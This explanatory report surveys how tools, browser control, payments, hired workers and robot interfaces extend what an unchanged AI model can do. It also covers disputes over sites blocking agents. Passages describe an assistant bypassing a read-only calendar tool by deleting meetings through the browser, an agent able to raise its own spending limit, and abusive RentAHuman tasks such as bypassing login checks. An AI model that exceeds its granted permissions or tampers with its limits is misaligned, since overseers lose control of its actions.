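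All of these counts omit tools that companies build for their own use, so Stein treats the public total as a lower bound. Public tools can appear months before the large AI companies offer the same function. An unofficial server for Google Calendar was on GitHub by December 5, 2024, while Anthropic added its own calendar tool in April 2025 and OpenAI added one in August 2025.

### What a 36-fold rise means for reach

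Stein matched each of the 177,436 tools to one job task. Together the tools covered 2,060 tasks, about 11% of the O\*NET list, with an average of 86 tools per task covered. These matches are less reliable than those to broad domains, and a browser tool that helps with hundreds of tasks was assigned to only one. Still, most new tools evidently supported the same kind of work as other tools, so a 36-fold rise in tools does not mean that a model can do 36 times as many tasks.

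A new tool extends reach only if it lifts the success rate on some task to the threshold θ. A longer list of tools can make the right one harder to choose, but a way to search the list can help. In a test by Tang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the required score on 61 of 100 tasks with an average of about 15 tools available. It succeeded on 64 tasks with 30 random tools added, but on only 54 with 50 added. When the researchers let the same model search the longer list by category, it succeeded on 66.

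The growth in use does not isolate the effect of tools either. Downloads grew about 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, much faster than the number of tools, but developers also released better models in that period, which gave people more reason to connect models to tools. Growth in calls from ChatGPT has the same problem, because the models behind ChatGPT also changed.

The rise in the number of tools means someone who kept a model from 2024 can connect it to many more services with little or no programming. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that DaVinci Resolve Studio, a video editor, and Cinema 4D, a 3D design program, added built-in MCP servers in September 2026. Even a server with three users extends what a model can do if one of them has a task that no other tool supports.

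Server counts give no extra weight to general-purpose tools. Desktop Commander can run any command on a computer and edit any file, but in Stein's data it counts as one server, the same as one that only searches for event tickets.

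## Browser and desktop control, and the sites that block it

A model can operate software through the interface built for people if its harness shows it the screen and carries out its clicks and keystrokes. It can then fill in the form on a dentist's booking page, for example, even though the page may have no API. Tools of this kind reach more software than purpose-built connectors do, because nearly all software has an interface for people and much of it has none for programs. They drove the later growth in action-tool downloads in Stein's data. They also leave more room for error, and they work on a website only if its owner lets the agent in.

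### One form, step by step

Suppose Ana asks an assistant to book a consultation for Tuesday, December 8, at 2 pm. The harness controls a browser through the MCP server of Playwright, a library for automating browsers. The model calls the tool `browser_navigate` with the address of the booking page. The server opens the page and returns a text snapshot of it, which in simplified form might look like this:

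```
- heading "Book a consultation"
- textbox "Date"       [ref=e4]
- textbox "Name"       [ref=e5]
- textbox "Email"      [ref=e6]
- button "Show times"  [ref=e7]
```

The snapshot comes from the page's accessibility tree, a structured description that browsers build for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. The model uses the references to identify controls. It asks the server to type the date into `e4`, fill in Ana's name and email address, and click `e7`. The next snapshot contains new buttons, including `"14:00" [ref=e10]`. The model clicks that button and then another to confirm. If the page shows "Enter a valid email address", the model reads the message in the following snapshot, corrects the field and tries again. Once a snapshot contains the confirmation, the model can tell Ana that she has an appointment.

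The same loop works with screenshots. The search company Perplexity sells a browser called Comet with an optional assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions. A model that works from a screenshot gives a position, such as 412 pixels from the left and 386 from the top, instead of a reference like `e10`. The harness clicks that position and takes another screenshot. If the position is slightly too low, the model may book the wrong time, such as 2:30.

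Agents can also use screenshots to control programs outside the browser. *MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with 201 tasks in ten desktop programs, including the 3D design program Blender and the code editor Visual Studio Code. Agents could look at the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, call the programs' functions through MCP, or do both.

### Pages that offer their own tools

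WebMCP, a proposed web standard, lets a site's developer spare the agent this search for buttons. The page itself registers tools with the browser, and the browser offers them to the agent. Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstrates this with a booking form much like Ana's. An agent that reads the page has to make sense of about 40 elements. The alternative is to choose among three tools, one of which takes the whole booking in a single call:

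```
{ "tool": "bookSlot",
  "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-08", "time": "14:00",
                 "name": "Ana Ruiz",
                 "email": "ana@example.com" } }
```

A WebMCP tool has a name, description and input schema in the same form as an ordinary MCP tool's, but its code runs in the open page instead of on a separate server. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) explains that the tool therefore works within the user's signed-in session, has the same access as the page's other code, and disappears when the user moves to a page that has not registered it. A developer can turn an existing form into a tool by adding a few attributes, so WebMCP mostly exposes things that a visitor could already do. It can still extend what a model can do if the model often fails to complete the form but seldom fails to call the tool correctly.

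Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP* describes declared tools as more reliable than simulated clicks and typing, because each click gives the agent another chance to misread the page. These errors compound. In MCPWorld, 45 of the 201 tasks take more than ten steps on the screen, and a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete ten in a row only about 82% of the time. This overstates the loss, because real agents recover from some mistakes. The demonstration by Google Chrome Labs compares how much the agent reads, not how often it succeeds.

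### Which models can use which route

| Route | What the model receives | What the model needs | What it can operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen control | Screenshots | Vision and accurate pointing | Almost any software with visible controls |
| Playwright's default mode | A text list of page elements | Text and tool calls | Web pages with a usable accessibility tree |
| WebMCP | Tool descriptions | Text and tool calls | Pages whose developers registered tools |

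A text-only model such as Llama 3.1 8B can't use a screenshot, but it can use a Playwright snapshot ("no vision models required", according to the project's documentation) if the page fits into its context. It can also call a WebMCP tool if the browser or an extension passes it the tool's description. Both routes let a model unchanged since 2024 operate web pages, though it is still weak at choosing the right calls in the right order.

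Some controls are missing from the accessibility tree. For example, a seat map drawn as a single picture may appear in the snapshot as one element, or not at all. Playwright's *Vision Mode* adds tools that click such controls by their coordinates, but the model again needs vision to locate them.

To control a desktop, a model must see the screen, point accurately and keep track of several windows. Zhu and Cai report that in the original study of OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, the best agent completed under 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed 72.4%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent later reached 38.1%, which OpenAI considered too unreliable for automating an operating system. Newer models have scored much higher. Those gains came with new weights, so someone who keeps using an old model doesn't benefit from them.

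### What a screen hides

An API call names the operation it requests, while the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer at that moment. Zhu and Cai list several things that can change this effect, including the window layout, timing, passing notifications and the program's hidden state. For example, a notification may cover the "Cancel" button between the screenshot and the click. A message that a file failed to save may disappear before the next screenshot, so the agent carries on as if the file had been saved.

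Yan and colleagues give the example of a developer who is debugging a program and tells the code editor to pause it at a chosen line. Nobody knows in advance when the program will reach that line, so a screenshot may miss the moment, and the details that matter exist only in the computer's memory. The researchers solved this by inserting checks into the applications' code, which they could do because all ten applications are open source. Someone whose agent operates a closed-source accounting program has to rely mostly on what the screen shows.

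Screen control can also let an assistant get around a restriction on one of its tools. Suppose Ana gives her assistant a read-only calendar tool and a browser signed in to her calendar. The assistant can then delete her meetings through the browser. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these exist, use the screen where they don't, and be subject to the same rules in both cases.

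Redesigned pages also cause failures. Microsoft warns that layout changes can make agents that read screenshots or page code less reliable, but gives no failure rate. Minor interface changes can break automation scripts, according to Yan and colleagues. As with changed tool descriptions, a model probably copes better than a script. The effect also depends on what changes. Moving the "Confirm" button may leave a Playwright snapshot almost unchanged, but replacing its label with an unlabelled icon could make the button unrecognizable in the snapshot's text while it stays obvious in a screenshot.

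WebMCP should protect agents from such changes as long as the developer keeps the tools working, but the proposal itself is still changing. Nabors (2026) reports in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that WebMCP's designers cut two functions in March, replaced a third some weeks later, and moved the whole interface to a different part of the browser's programming model. A site that adopted the earliest version has had to update its code.

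### How sites recognize and refuse agents

The discussion so far assumes that the site admits the agent, but its owner can refuse in several ways. A CAPTCHA gives visitors a short test, such as picking out the photographs that contain traffic lights, designed to be easier for people than for programs. Bot detection runs in the background and compares a visitor's network address, browser and behavior with those of known automated visitors. An owner can also forbid agents in the terms of service, which bind the customer who accepted them even if the site can't detect the agent.

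Many website owners rely on Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors, to detect automated visitors. In July 2025, Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers on newly added sites unless the owner allowed them. Crawlers copy pages in bulk, often to train models. Ana's assistant visits one page to book her an appointment, so an owner might well want to block crawlers but allow the assistant. To do that, the site must be able to tell them apart.

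Agents can help by identifying themselves. Each request from a browser includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, and an agent can declare itself there. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that Cloudflare supports, lets sites verify who operates an agent. The operator publishes a cryptographic key and signs each request, and the site checks the signature. The site's owner can then admit one company's agent and turn away another's. Operators who expect to be turned away have less reason to identify their agents. Such schemes may also favor large companies, since a person who runs an old open-weight model at home has no recognized operator to vouch for its requests.

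### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are in a closely watched dispute over how the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser identifies itself. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use the Amazon store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, without a user-agent string that would have identified it and allowed Amazon to block it. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, a new version of Comet regained access in less than a day. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself. That October, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".

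Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main federal law against hacking) and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order during Perplexity's appeal, and on August 4 three of its judges set the order aside.

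The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, because its servers direct an assistant that acts autonomously. It relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, which kept causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Smith, writing for the panel, replied that the court in that case had simply assumed access. Comet runs on the user's own machine, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but in the panel's view that does not by itself amount to accessing Amazon's computers; the user accesses them, using the assistant as a tool. The judges added that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping the assistant gain access.

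The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had said the assistant might not pick the best price or delivery method, and that it created security risks, but the examples from Amazon's expert did not involve Amazon.com.

The ruling concerned a temporary order, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims with the evidence so far. Smith limited it to the facts before the court. A service that runs the browser on its own computers would present different facts, because those computers would contact Amazon directly. The court's reasoning seems to fit a person who runs a downloaded model and a browser at home even better than it fits a Comet user, since no AI company is involved. But the panel left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which also apply to the home user.

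In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, leaving the August decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). That is the latest ruling, but the lawsuit continues. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

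The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's assistant. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the store's Conditions of Use. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the store's personalized recommendations. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from Muse. It said when it launched Muse that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon compares such agents to food delivery apps, which it says must respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Supporters of agents would compare them to a browser that fills in a saved address, as Perplexity did in court. Each comparison fits part of what an agent does, and the August ruling decided only which one suits an anti-hacking law.

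### How often agents get blocked

There are few public measurements of how often live sites block agents, and the best-known tests cannot provide them. WebArena tests web agents on its own copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, while OSWorld runs real applications on virtual machines that researchers can reset. These setups make results repeatable, but a copied shop has no owner who might want to block agents. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent completed 58.1% of WebArena's tasks, a score that measures how well it operated pages that were open to it.

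For a live site, the chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(site admits the agent) × P(agent completes the task, once admitted)

In an invented example, if a site admits an agent on 70% of visits and the agent then completes 90% of its tasks, it succeeds 63% of the time. That is below the threshold θ of 0.8, so the task is out of its reach. Even a perfect model would succeed only 70% of the time, so on such a site permission limits reach more than the quality of the weights does. Real numbers would differ greatly from site to site. At Amazon, the probability that Muse is admitted may have fallen from close to 1 to close to 0 within a weekend.

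### Whether the web is opening or closing

Agents gained better ways to operate web pages in 2026. WebMCP, which lets sites offer tools to agents, was developed jointly by engineers at Google and Microsoft and first appeared in a test version of Chrome, VentureBeat reported. By September, Nabors writes, it had reached ChatGPT's built-in browser and a public trial in Chrome. OpenAI was also campaigning for developers to adopt it, along with Google Chrome, Shopify, Cloudflare and others, though Cloudflare also helps some site owners keep AI systems out. Microsoft's Edge had its own trial by December. WebMCP is still a draft, however, and the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which wrote it, states that it is not on the formal track to becoming a web standard. Sites in a trial may also withdraw their tools later, so WebMCP has probably expanded what agents can do on the web only slightly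 so far.

Some sites have become more open to agents and others less, depending on what they gain from them. A small shop that an assistant recommends may win a customer it wouldn't otherwise have had. Amazon has its own AI agents and wants customers to see its personalized recommendations, so it has reasons to keep other companies' agents out. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

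An unchanged agent could probably use slightly more sites in 2026 than before, because the new tools add to what it could already do and the Ninth Circuit removed one legal threat. But access narrowed at Amazon, the largest American online store, where a great deal of the buying takes place. An old model may therefore be able to book more appointments than a year ago but still be unable to order from Amazon.

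## Rented computers, payments and hired people

An agent that can use a website may still be unable to finish its task, because the task requires another computer, money or a person at a particular address. Cloud companies rent out computers through APIs, payment systems accept requests from software, and at least one marketplace lets agents hire people. An unchanged model can use all of these if somebody gives it an account and pays the bills.

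### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computer, usually a virtual one, that a customer rents for as long as a job lasts. If the model runs a destructive command there, the command damages the sandbox and not the customer's laptop. The model can still do harm elsewhere if it has internet access and passwords. The model doesn't have to run in the sandbox, because the harness can send its commands there.

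Cloudflare offers a short example program that starts a sandbox, copies a software project into it from GitHub, runs the project's tests and reports whether they passed. An agent can also have the model read the error messages, edit the code and run the tests again. According to InfoQ (2026), each of Cloudflare's full sandboxes provides a complete operating system, and a customer on the standard plan can run up to 15,000 of the smallest size at once.

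Since Cloudflare's *New CPU Pricing for Containers and Sandboxes* (2025), customers have paid for processor time only while the processor is working. Suppose an agent keeps a sandbox with 4 GiB of memory and 10 GB of disk space for an hour, and uses one processor 20% of the time. At Cloudflare's listed rates this costs about five cents:

```
processor:  3,600 s × 20%   × $0.00002     = $0.0144
memory:     3,600 s × 4 GiB × $0.0000025   = $0.0360
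disk:       3,600 s × 10 GB × $0.00000007  = $0.0025
total                                      ≈ $0.053
```

Cloudflare charges separately for network traffic and for the services that manage the sandbox.

Cheap sandboxes can help a frozen model complete more tasks by letting it make several attempts and keep one that passes a test. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that fixes a bug 30% of the time would then fix it in at least one of ten sandboxes about 97% of the time. The real gain is smaller because attempts by the same model often fail in the same way. The method also requires a test that recognizes a correct result.

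Other companies rent out more specialized computers. Kernel, for example, runs browsers in the cloud, and customers on its free plan can use five at once. The owner of an old model can use these instead of running a browser at home, though the August ruling in Perplexity's favour may not cover hosted browsers.

### Opening an account and launching a website

Renting a computer normally requires a person to open an account, enter card details and copy an access key into a program. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could do most of this through a protocol it had designed with Stripe. In its demonstration, an agent starts without a Cloudflare account and finishes with a working application at a newly registered web address:

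1. The user installs Stripe's command-line program, signs in to Stripe, starts a project and tells the agent what to build.
2. The agent runs `stripe projects catalog`, which lists the available services.
3. The agent runs `stripe projects add cloudflare/registrar:domain` to register a domain. Stripe confirms the user's identity to Cloudflare, which creates an account and returns credentials for the agent to use.
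4. Stripe sends Cloudflare a payment token that stands in for the user's card, and Cloudflare charges the domain to it.
5. The agent uses the credentials to upload the application.

The user must also accept Cloudflare's terms of service, add a payment method if Stripe has none on file, and approve the agent's access if they already have a Cloudflare account. Stripe recommends signing in, linking accounts and adding a card before the agent starts, so that no browser window interrupts it. The agent can then work on its own, though it may still ask for approval.

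More than 60 providers take part in the scheme, and their services include databases, email, telephone services and cloud browsers. One of the Stripe templates builds an application that mails paper letters to cancel gym memberships. An agent that uses it can get a letter printed and delivered without controlling a printer or leaving the command line.

Assistants can make similar purchases through MCP. OSIR's *Your AI Agent Can Now Buy the Domain Too* (2026), a domain seller's promotional page, shows an assistant finding a domain for $10.39 a year plus fees, stating the price, and completing the purchase after the user answers "yes".

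A model from 2024 could in principle do the same, since the commands are short pieces of text and Stripe supplies written instructions for agents. But Cloudflare's demonstration shows only one successful run, not how often any model succeeds. Stripe reports that agents make 70% of the requests for API resources sent through its command-line program. This suggests that agents use this kind of interface heavily, but the figure covers many activities besides opening accounts.

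### A card payment with a spending limit

If the agent now needs Kernel's $200-a-month plan, it runs a command to upgrade. Stripe then gives Kernel a Shared Payment Token, a credential that lets Kernel charge the user's card for that upgrade. Neither Kernel nor the agent sees the card number. The user authorized the purchase in advance by saving a card and letting the agent spend up to a limit.

In this case the payment may fail. Cloudflare says the default limit is $100 a month for each provider, while Kernel warns that it is often $50. Both are below $200, so the agent has to ask the user to raise the limit.

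Stripe applies the limit to each provider separately, so a user's total spending can exceed it. With a $100 limit, three providers can charge a total of $300 a month, and 60 could charge $6,000. A user who wants a fixed total has to divide it among the providers. The program that the agent operates also includes the command that changes the limit, so a careful user would have the harness block that command.

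Card networks have introduced similar arrangements for shopping. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes Visa tools that let agents pay without giving merchants the user's card number, and a Mastercard program that lets verified agents buy things within limits the user sets. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has the user sign a mandate, a digital record of what the agent may buy.

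### An x402 payment, step by step

Some payment systems let an agent buy one thing at a time without opening an account with the seller. According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), x402, developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, is by far the most used of several new protocols for agents. x402 is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone almost unused since the early web.

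Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes the exchange that follows. The agent's harness requests the forecast, and the server replies with code 402 and its payment terms. The harness then repeats the request with a signed authorization to transfer one cent to the seller. A company, called a facilitator, verifies the authorization and records the transfer on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. The server can then send the forecast.

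The money is usually USDC, a digital token whose issuer, Circle, keeps its value at one dollar. Ling, Zhou and colleagues explain in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) that the facilitator pays the blockchain's transaction fee but cannot authorize a payment. Only a person or software with access to the wallet's secret key can do that. A harness can require the user to approve every signature or can sign small payments automatically.

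| | Card through Stripe Projects | x402 |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorizes the payment | The cardholder, in advance and up to a limit | Whoever controls the wallet's key |
| Where identity checks apply | At Stripe, and at providers that require them | Outside the protocol, at some exchanges, wallet companies and sellers |
| What the seller needs | An agreement with Stripe | An address that can receive USDC |

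Exchanges that sell USDC for ordinary money usually check their customers' identity, but a wallet can also receive USDC from another wallet, and the blockchain does not record who controls either one. Some companies are adding their own checks. In August 2026, Cloudflare launched a service that lets agents prove they are acting for a user and spend from a linked wallet. Grigera Naón reports that in September, Cloudflare's separate system for charging agents through x402 was still in a closed test for eligible buyers and sellers in the United States.

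### How much agents actually spend

The public ledger makes x402 payments easy to count, but many are not purchases. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made from September 2025 to June 2026 on Base, the main blockchain for x402. They traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went, then sorted the payments by whether any value left a group of linked wallets.

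| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any identified group | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times. In another case, 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments to their operator's main wallet, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the 337. Facilitators cover the fees, so such traffic costs the operator almost nothing. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost facilitators about $356,000.

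Only $187,861, or about $670 a day, demonstrably reached independent services in Coinbase's public catalogue. This figure excludes payments to services outside the catalogue. The upper estimate is $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day, which Ling and colleagues could not show was fake. It includes payments between linked wallets, because a company that manages wallets for real customers could produce the same pattern. The true amount lies somewhere between the two figures. Even the upper figure is small for a payment system that the largest card networks support.

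Even genuine payments may not come from AI models. TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, excluded about half of the $52.7 million in its data by removing payments from wallets to themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. The company points out that an agent and an ordinary scheduled program leave the same record, so the remaining half does not measure AI spending.

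An agent can also buy fewer things than it appears. Coinbase's catalogue advertised 25,163 paid resources on Base in June 2026, but their payments went to only 811 addresses, and only 249 of those had ever received $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still replied with a request for payment. Stein's count of payment servers has a similar weakness, since it counts ways to pay rather than sellers with something useful to offer.

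*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* reports that monthly x402 volume peaked in late 2025 and then fell. The three wallets were paying themselves around then, so part of the fall may be a loss of fake traffic. Large companies have continued to invest. In July 2026, American Express, Mastercard, Visa and Stripe joined the foundation that maintains x402 (Dautner, 2026, *Visa, Stripe join AI protocol project*).

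Card purchases could be growing much faster, but they don't appear on a public ledger. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Mastercard's head of product called the sudden arrival of personal agents such as Muse a "turning point". Mastercard sells payment services for agents, so it has an interest in that view. Muse also arrived after the period Ling and colleagues studied.

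### Hiring a person through an API

An agent that can pay can also hire people. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026 for this purpose, offers an API and an MCP server as well as a website. An agent can search for workers by location, skill and hourly rate, then post a task with a description, a price and the number of people needed. For example, a travel guide's agent could check whether a café in Lisbon is still open by offering $15 for a photograph of its entrance taken that afternoon.

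Workers apply, and the agent picks one after reading their profiles. The worker walks to the café and submits the photograph. The agent inspects it and marks the task complete, and the marketplace then releases the payment it has held in escrow. A text-only model couldn't inspect the photograph, but it could ask the worker to copy out the opening hours from the door.

A model can get physical tasks done without a robot by hiring a person, who already has the necessary abilities. A robot sent to the café would have to cross streets, climb steps and recognize the right door, while a worker can do all this from a sentence of instructions and ask a neighbour if the café has moved. The model only has to describe the job clearly, choose a suitable person and judge the result. Language models from 2024 could already write such instructions, so the marketplace lets them attempt physical tasks without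 any change to their weights.

Judging the result may be the hardest part for an old model. A worker could send a photograph from last year, or one of a different café. The agent could ask for a second photograph or hire another worker to check, but each check costs money and the second worker may be no more honest.

### Who was posting tasks in February 2026

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026. Identifiers on the tasks showed that 204 came through the website, 52 through an API key and 47 through MCP. The last two groups make up 99 tasks, or 32.7%.

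That percentage doesn't measure the share of tasks posted by AI, because a person can write a program that uses an API key, and a person may approve every task that an agent posts through MCP. An agent that controls a browser would also be counted among the website users. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation in some accounts. One MCP account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart, and some tasks included instructions to send results to an address that only a program on the poster's own computer could use. A simple script could produce these signs as easily as a language model could.

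Workers could do 91.7% of the tasks remotely, even though physical presence is what makes such a marketplace distinctive. One exception was a request from an MCP account for someone to meet a person at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Other tasks involved software development, design work or telephone calls. The median price was $25 per worker, and over a third of the tasks paid less than $10.

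The two researchers independently looked for abuse and agreed closely on which tasks were suspicious. They sorted these into six categories: fraudulent accounts, impersonation, information gathering, manipulation of social media, help getting past login checks, and abuse of referral bonuses. Information gathering was the largest, with 12 tasks, but at least seven of those asked workers to phone an organization for facts such as its opening hours, which someone might want for a harmless reason such as compiling a travel guide.

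The total is also uncertain. The six categories contain 35 entries, but a later test in the same paper includes 51 abusive tasks, so between about 11% and 17% of the 303 tasks were abusive. In that test, seven simple screening rules caught all 51 and wrongly flagged one other task. But the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same 303 tasks, so they would probably do worse on new ones.

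Most posted jobs were never recorded as done. The tasks offered places for 12,049 workers. Mehta and Deshkumar report in one table that posters filled 0.8% of these places, but in the text they appear to count 295, which would be 2.4%. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One of the researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as it required and sent a screenshot, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many posters get free work this way. A single trial cannot establish that, and some posters may have closed tasks they no longer needed.

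These data cover one platform in its first two weeks, and 57% of the tasks date from the launch period. Curiosity and publicity probably attracted many of the early posters. Software could post jobs and people applied for them, with a median of 29 applications per task, but the data don't measure how often an agent gets a useful result.

### Money, identity and liability

A frozen model has no money, so someone has to fund its wallet or let it use a card. An hour in a small sandbox costs about five cents, while the median task on RentAHuman paid each worker $25, about 500 times as much. An agent can afford to waste hundreds of sandbox hours on failed attempts, but hiring the wrong person ten times at that rate would cost its owner $250.

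Accounts must also belong to a legal person. Stripe's terms, updated in March (Stripe, 2026), require a user of Stripe Projects to be old enough to sign a contract, not under government sanctions, and acting as a business or professional. Stripe may verify the user's identity and can end access at any time. These conditions apply to the user, not the model, so a person who runs an old open-weight model at home can qualify without any AI company's approval.

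Stripe's terms also make users responsible for everything their agents buy, including purchases that result from a bug, a misunderstanding or a hallucination, unless a technical error by Stripe caused them. A user whose agent registers 40 domains by mistake has to pay for all 40, up to the spending limit.

Responsibility is harder to trace when an agent hires a person. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including every account that used MCP or an API key. A worker who accepted a job therefore couldn't tell whether a person or a program had written it, and might unknowingly help with fraud. The police can find the worker by name and address, but the poster may be only a display name that changes between tasks.

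Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model may hold broad credentials while a capable one has no authority to act. An old model with a funded account can therefore hire a photographer or launch a website, while a much better model without a funded account cannot. But the weaker model is likely to waste more of the money, so its owner has a reason to set a lower spending limit.

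## Laboratory instruments and robots

An agent can do some physical jobs without hiring a person, by sending commands to a machine. It can set an incubator's temperature, take a picture through a microscope or send a wheeled robot down a corridor. Tools for physical equipment were rare in Stein's count, but in 2026 several projects made such equipment much easier to connect. How much an unchanged model gains depends on how much of the work the machine and its software already do.

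### From an instruction to a motor

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to measure the samples on plate 7. A robot arm has to carry the plate from a shelf to a plate reader, an instrument that measures many small samples at once. The request passes through several layers before anything moves:

| Layer | Example | What usually does this work |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Measure plate 7" | Language model |
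| Device command | Move the gripper to a position above the shelf | Language model, a program or a robot model |
| Driver | Translate the command into the arm's own code | Conventional software |
| Controller | Compare each joint's angle with its target and correct it | Conventional software or electronics |
| Motor | Turn the joint | Hardware |

A language model typically takes seconds to write a request. A robot arm that waited that long for each small correction would overshoot its target, so the model sets the target and leaves the arm's controller to reach it. Some machines need much faster corrections than an arm. The innermost control loop of one laser system at QuEra, a quantum computing company, works in microseconds.

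The system must also work out how to move the arm. If the plate's position is known, conventional code can calculate an obstacle-free path and the joint angles along it. This is much harder for a crumpled shirt, which never has the same shape twice. Many companies therefore use a separate robot model, a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) describe this division at Figure and Google DeepMind, where a language model plans and a robot model carries out the plan. Figure's planner had only 7 billion weights. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that movement rather than planning limited demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher.

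A language model can use a robot model as a tool. If someone trains a better robot model and connects it, a frozen language model can start getting towels folded. This gain still comes from new weights, but they are in the robot model.

### Connecting to robots that already exist

The Robot Operating System (ROS) divides a robot's software into programs that exchange messages. A program can read a stream of data called a topic, such as the camera's images, or publish to one, such as the wheels' target speed. It can also request a single operation, called a service, or a longer job that reports its progress, called an action.

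ROS MCP makes these available to a language model. According to its package page, *ROS MCP Server*, the owner only has to add one program, rosbridge, to the robot's existing setup. The model can then list the topics, services and actions, look up the type of data each one takes, read the sensors and send commands. A request to roll forward at 0.2 metres per second might look like this:

```
topic:    /cmd_vel
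message:  { "linear":  { "x": 0.2 },
            "angular": { "z": 0.0 } }
```

The developers' announcement, *ROS MCP Server Release!*, adds that the server works with both generations of ROS and with any language model. The server can therefore connect an old model to an old robot without changing either.

Other libraries hide more of the detail. In Strands Robots, which Amazon Web Services supports, a developer writes `Robot("ur10e")` to get a simulated industrial arm and gives it to an agent as a tool. Strands Agents' *Robots working together* explains that adding `mode="real"` makes the same agent code drive the physical arm. Hugging Face, which has a robotics library called LeRobot, is adding support for a new standard that covers both laboratory instruments and robots.

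### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic released that standard, the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), as a research preview on August 27, 2026. It developed MHS with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia. Anthropic says that laboratories and factories typically take weeks or months to integrate their equipment, because each device has its own programming interface, and that MHS cuts this to hours or minutes.

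Each device gets a driver with two basic commands, `read` and `write`. A program reads a temperature or writes a new target temperature the same way on every device. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can discover it without anyone building a link between the agent and the device.

A model also needs facts that the device's code may not contain, such as the weight of a robot arm. These are often in paper manuals or known only to the technician. The user adds them to the driver in ordinary language, or answers questions from an agent that writes them down. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. For an incubator, an invented and simplified version might be:

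```
device:     incubator_2
read:       temperature (°C), door (open or closed)
write:      target_temperature (°C), from 4 to 45
interlock:  no heating while the door is open
note:       takes about 20 minutes to warm up by 10 °C
```

The driver's limits protect the equipment better than the experiment. If the model sets a target of 80 °C, the driver rejects it, but it accepts a target of 42 °C, which may kill the cells inside.

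The agent can send its commands through MCP, a command line or code files. Code files matter most when the work is too fast or too long for the model to supervise each step. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to check how far the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood how the beam responded. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command and no further reasoning.

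MHS works with any model, including OpenAI's and open-source ones, according to *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with new way for scientists* (Forlini, 2026). It doesn't work with equipment that has no programming interface, and Anthropic is asking manufacturers to add one. Laboratories must apply for access during the preview. Anthropic plans to make the standard open source later, and only then could anyone with a downloaded model and a suitable instrument use it freely.

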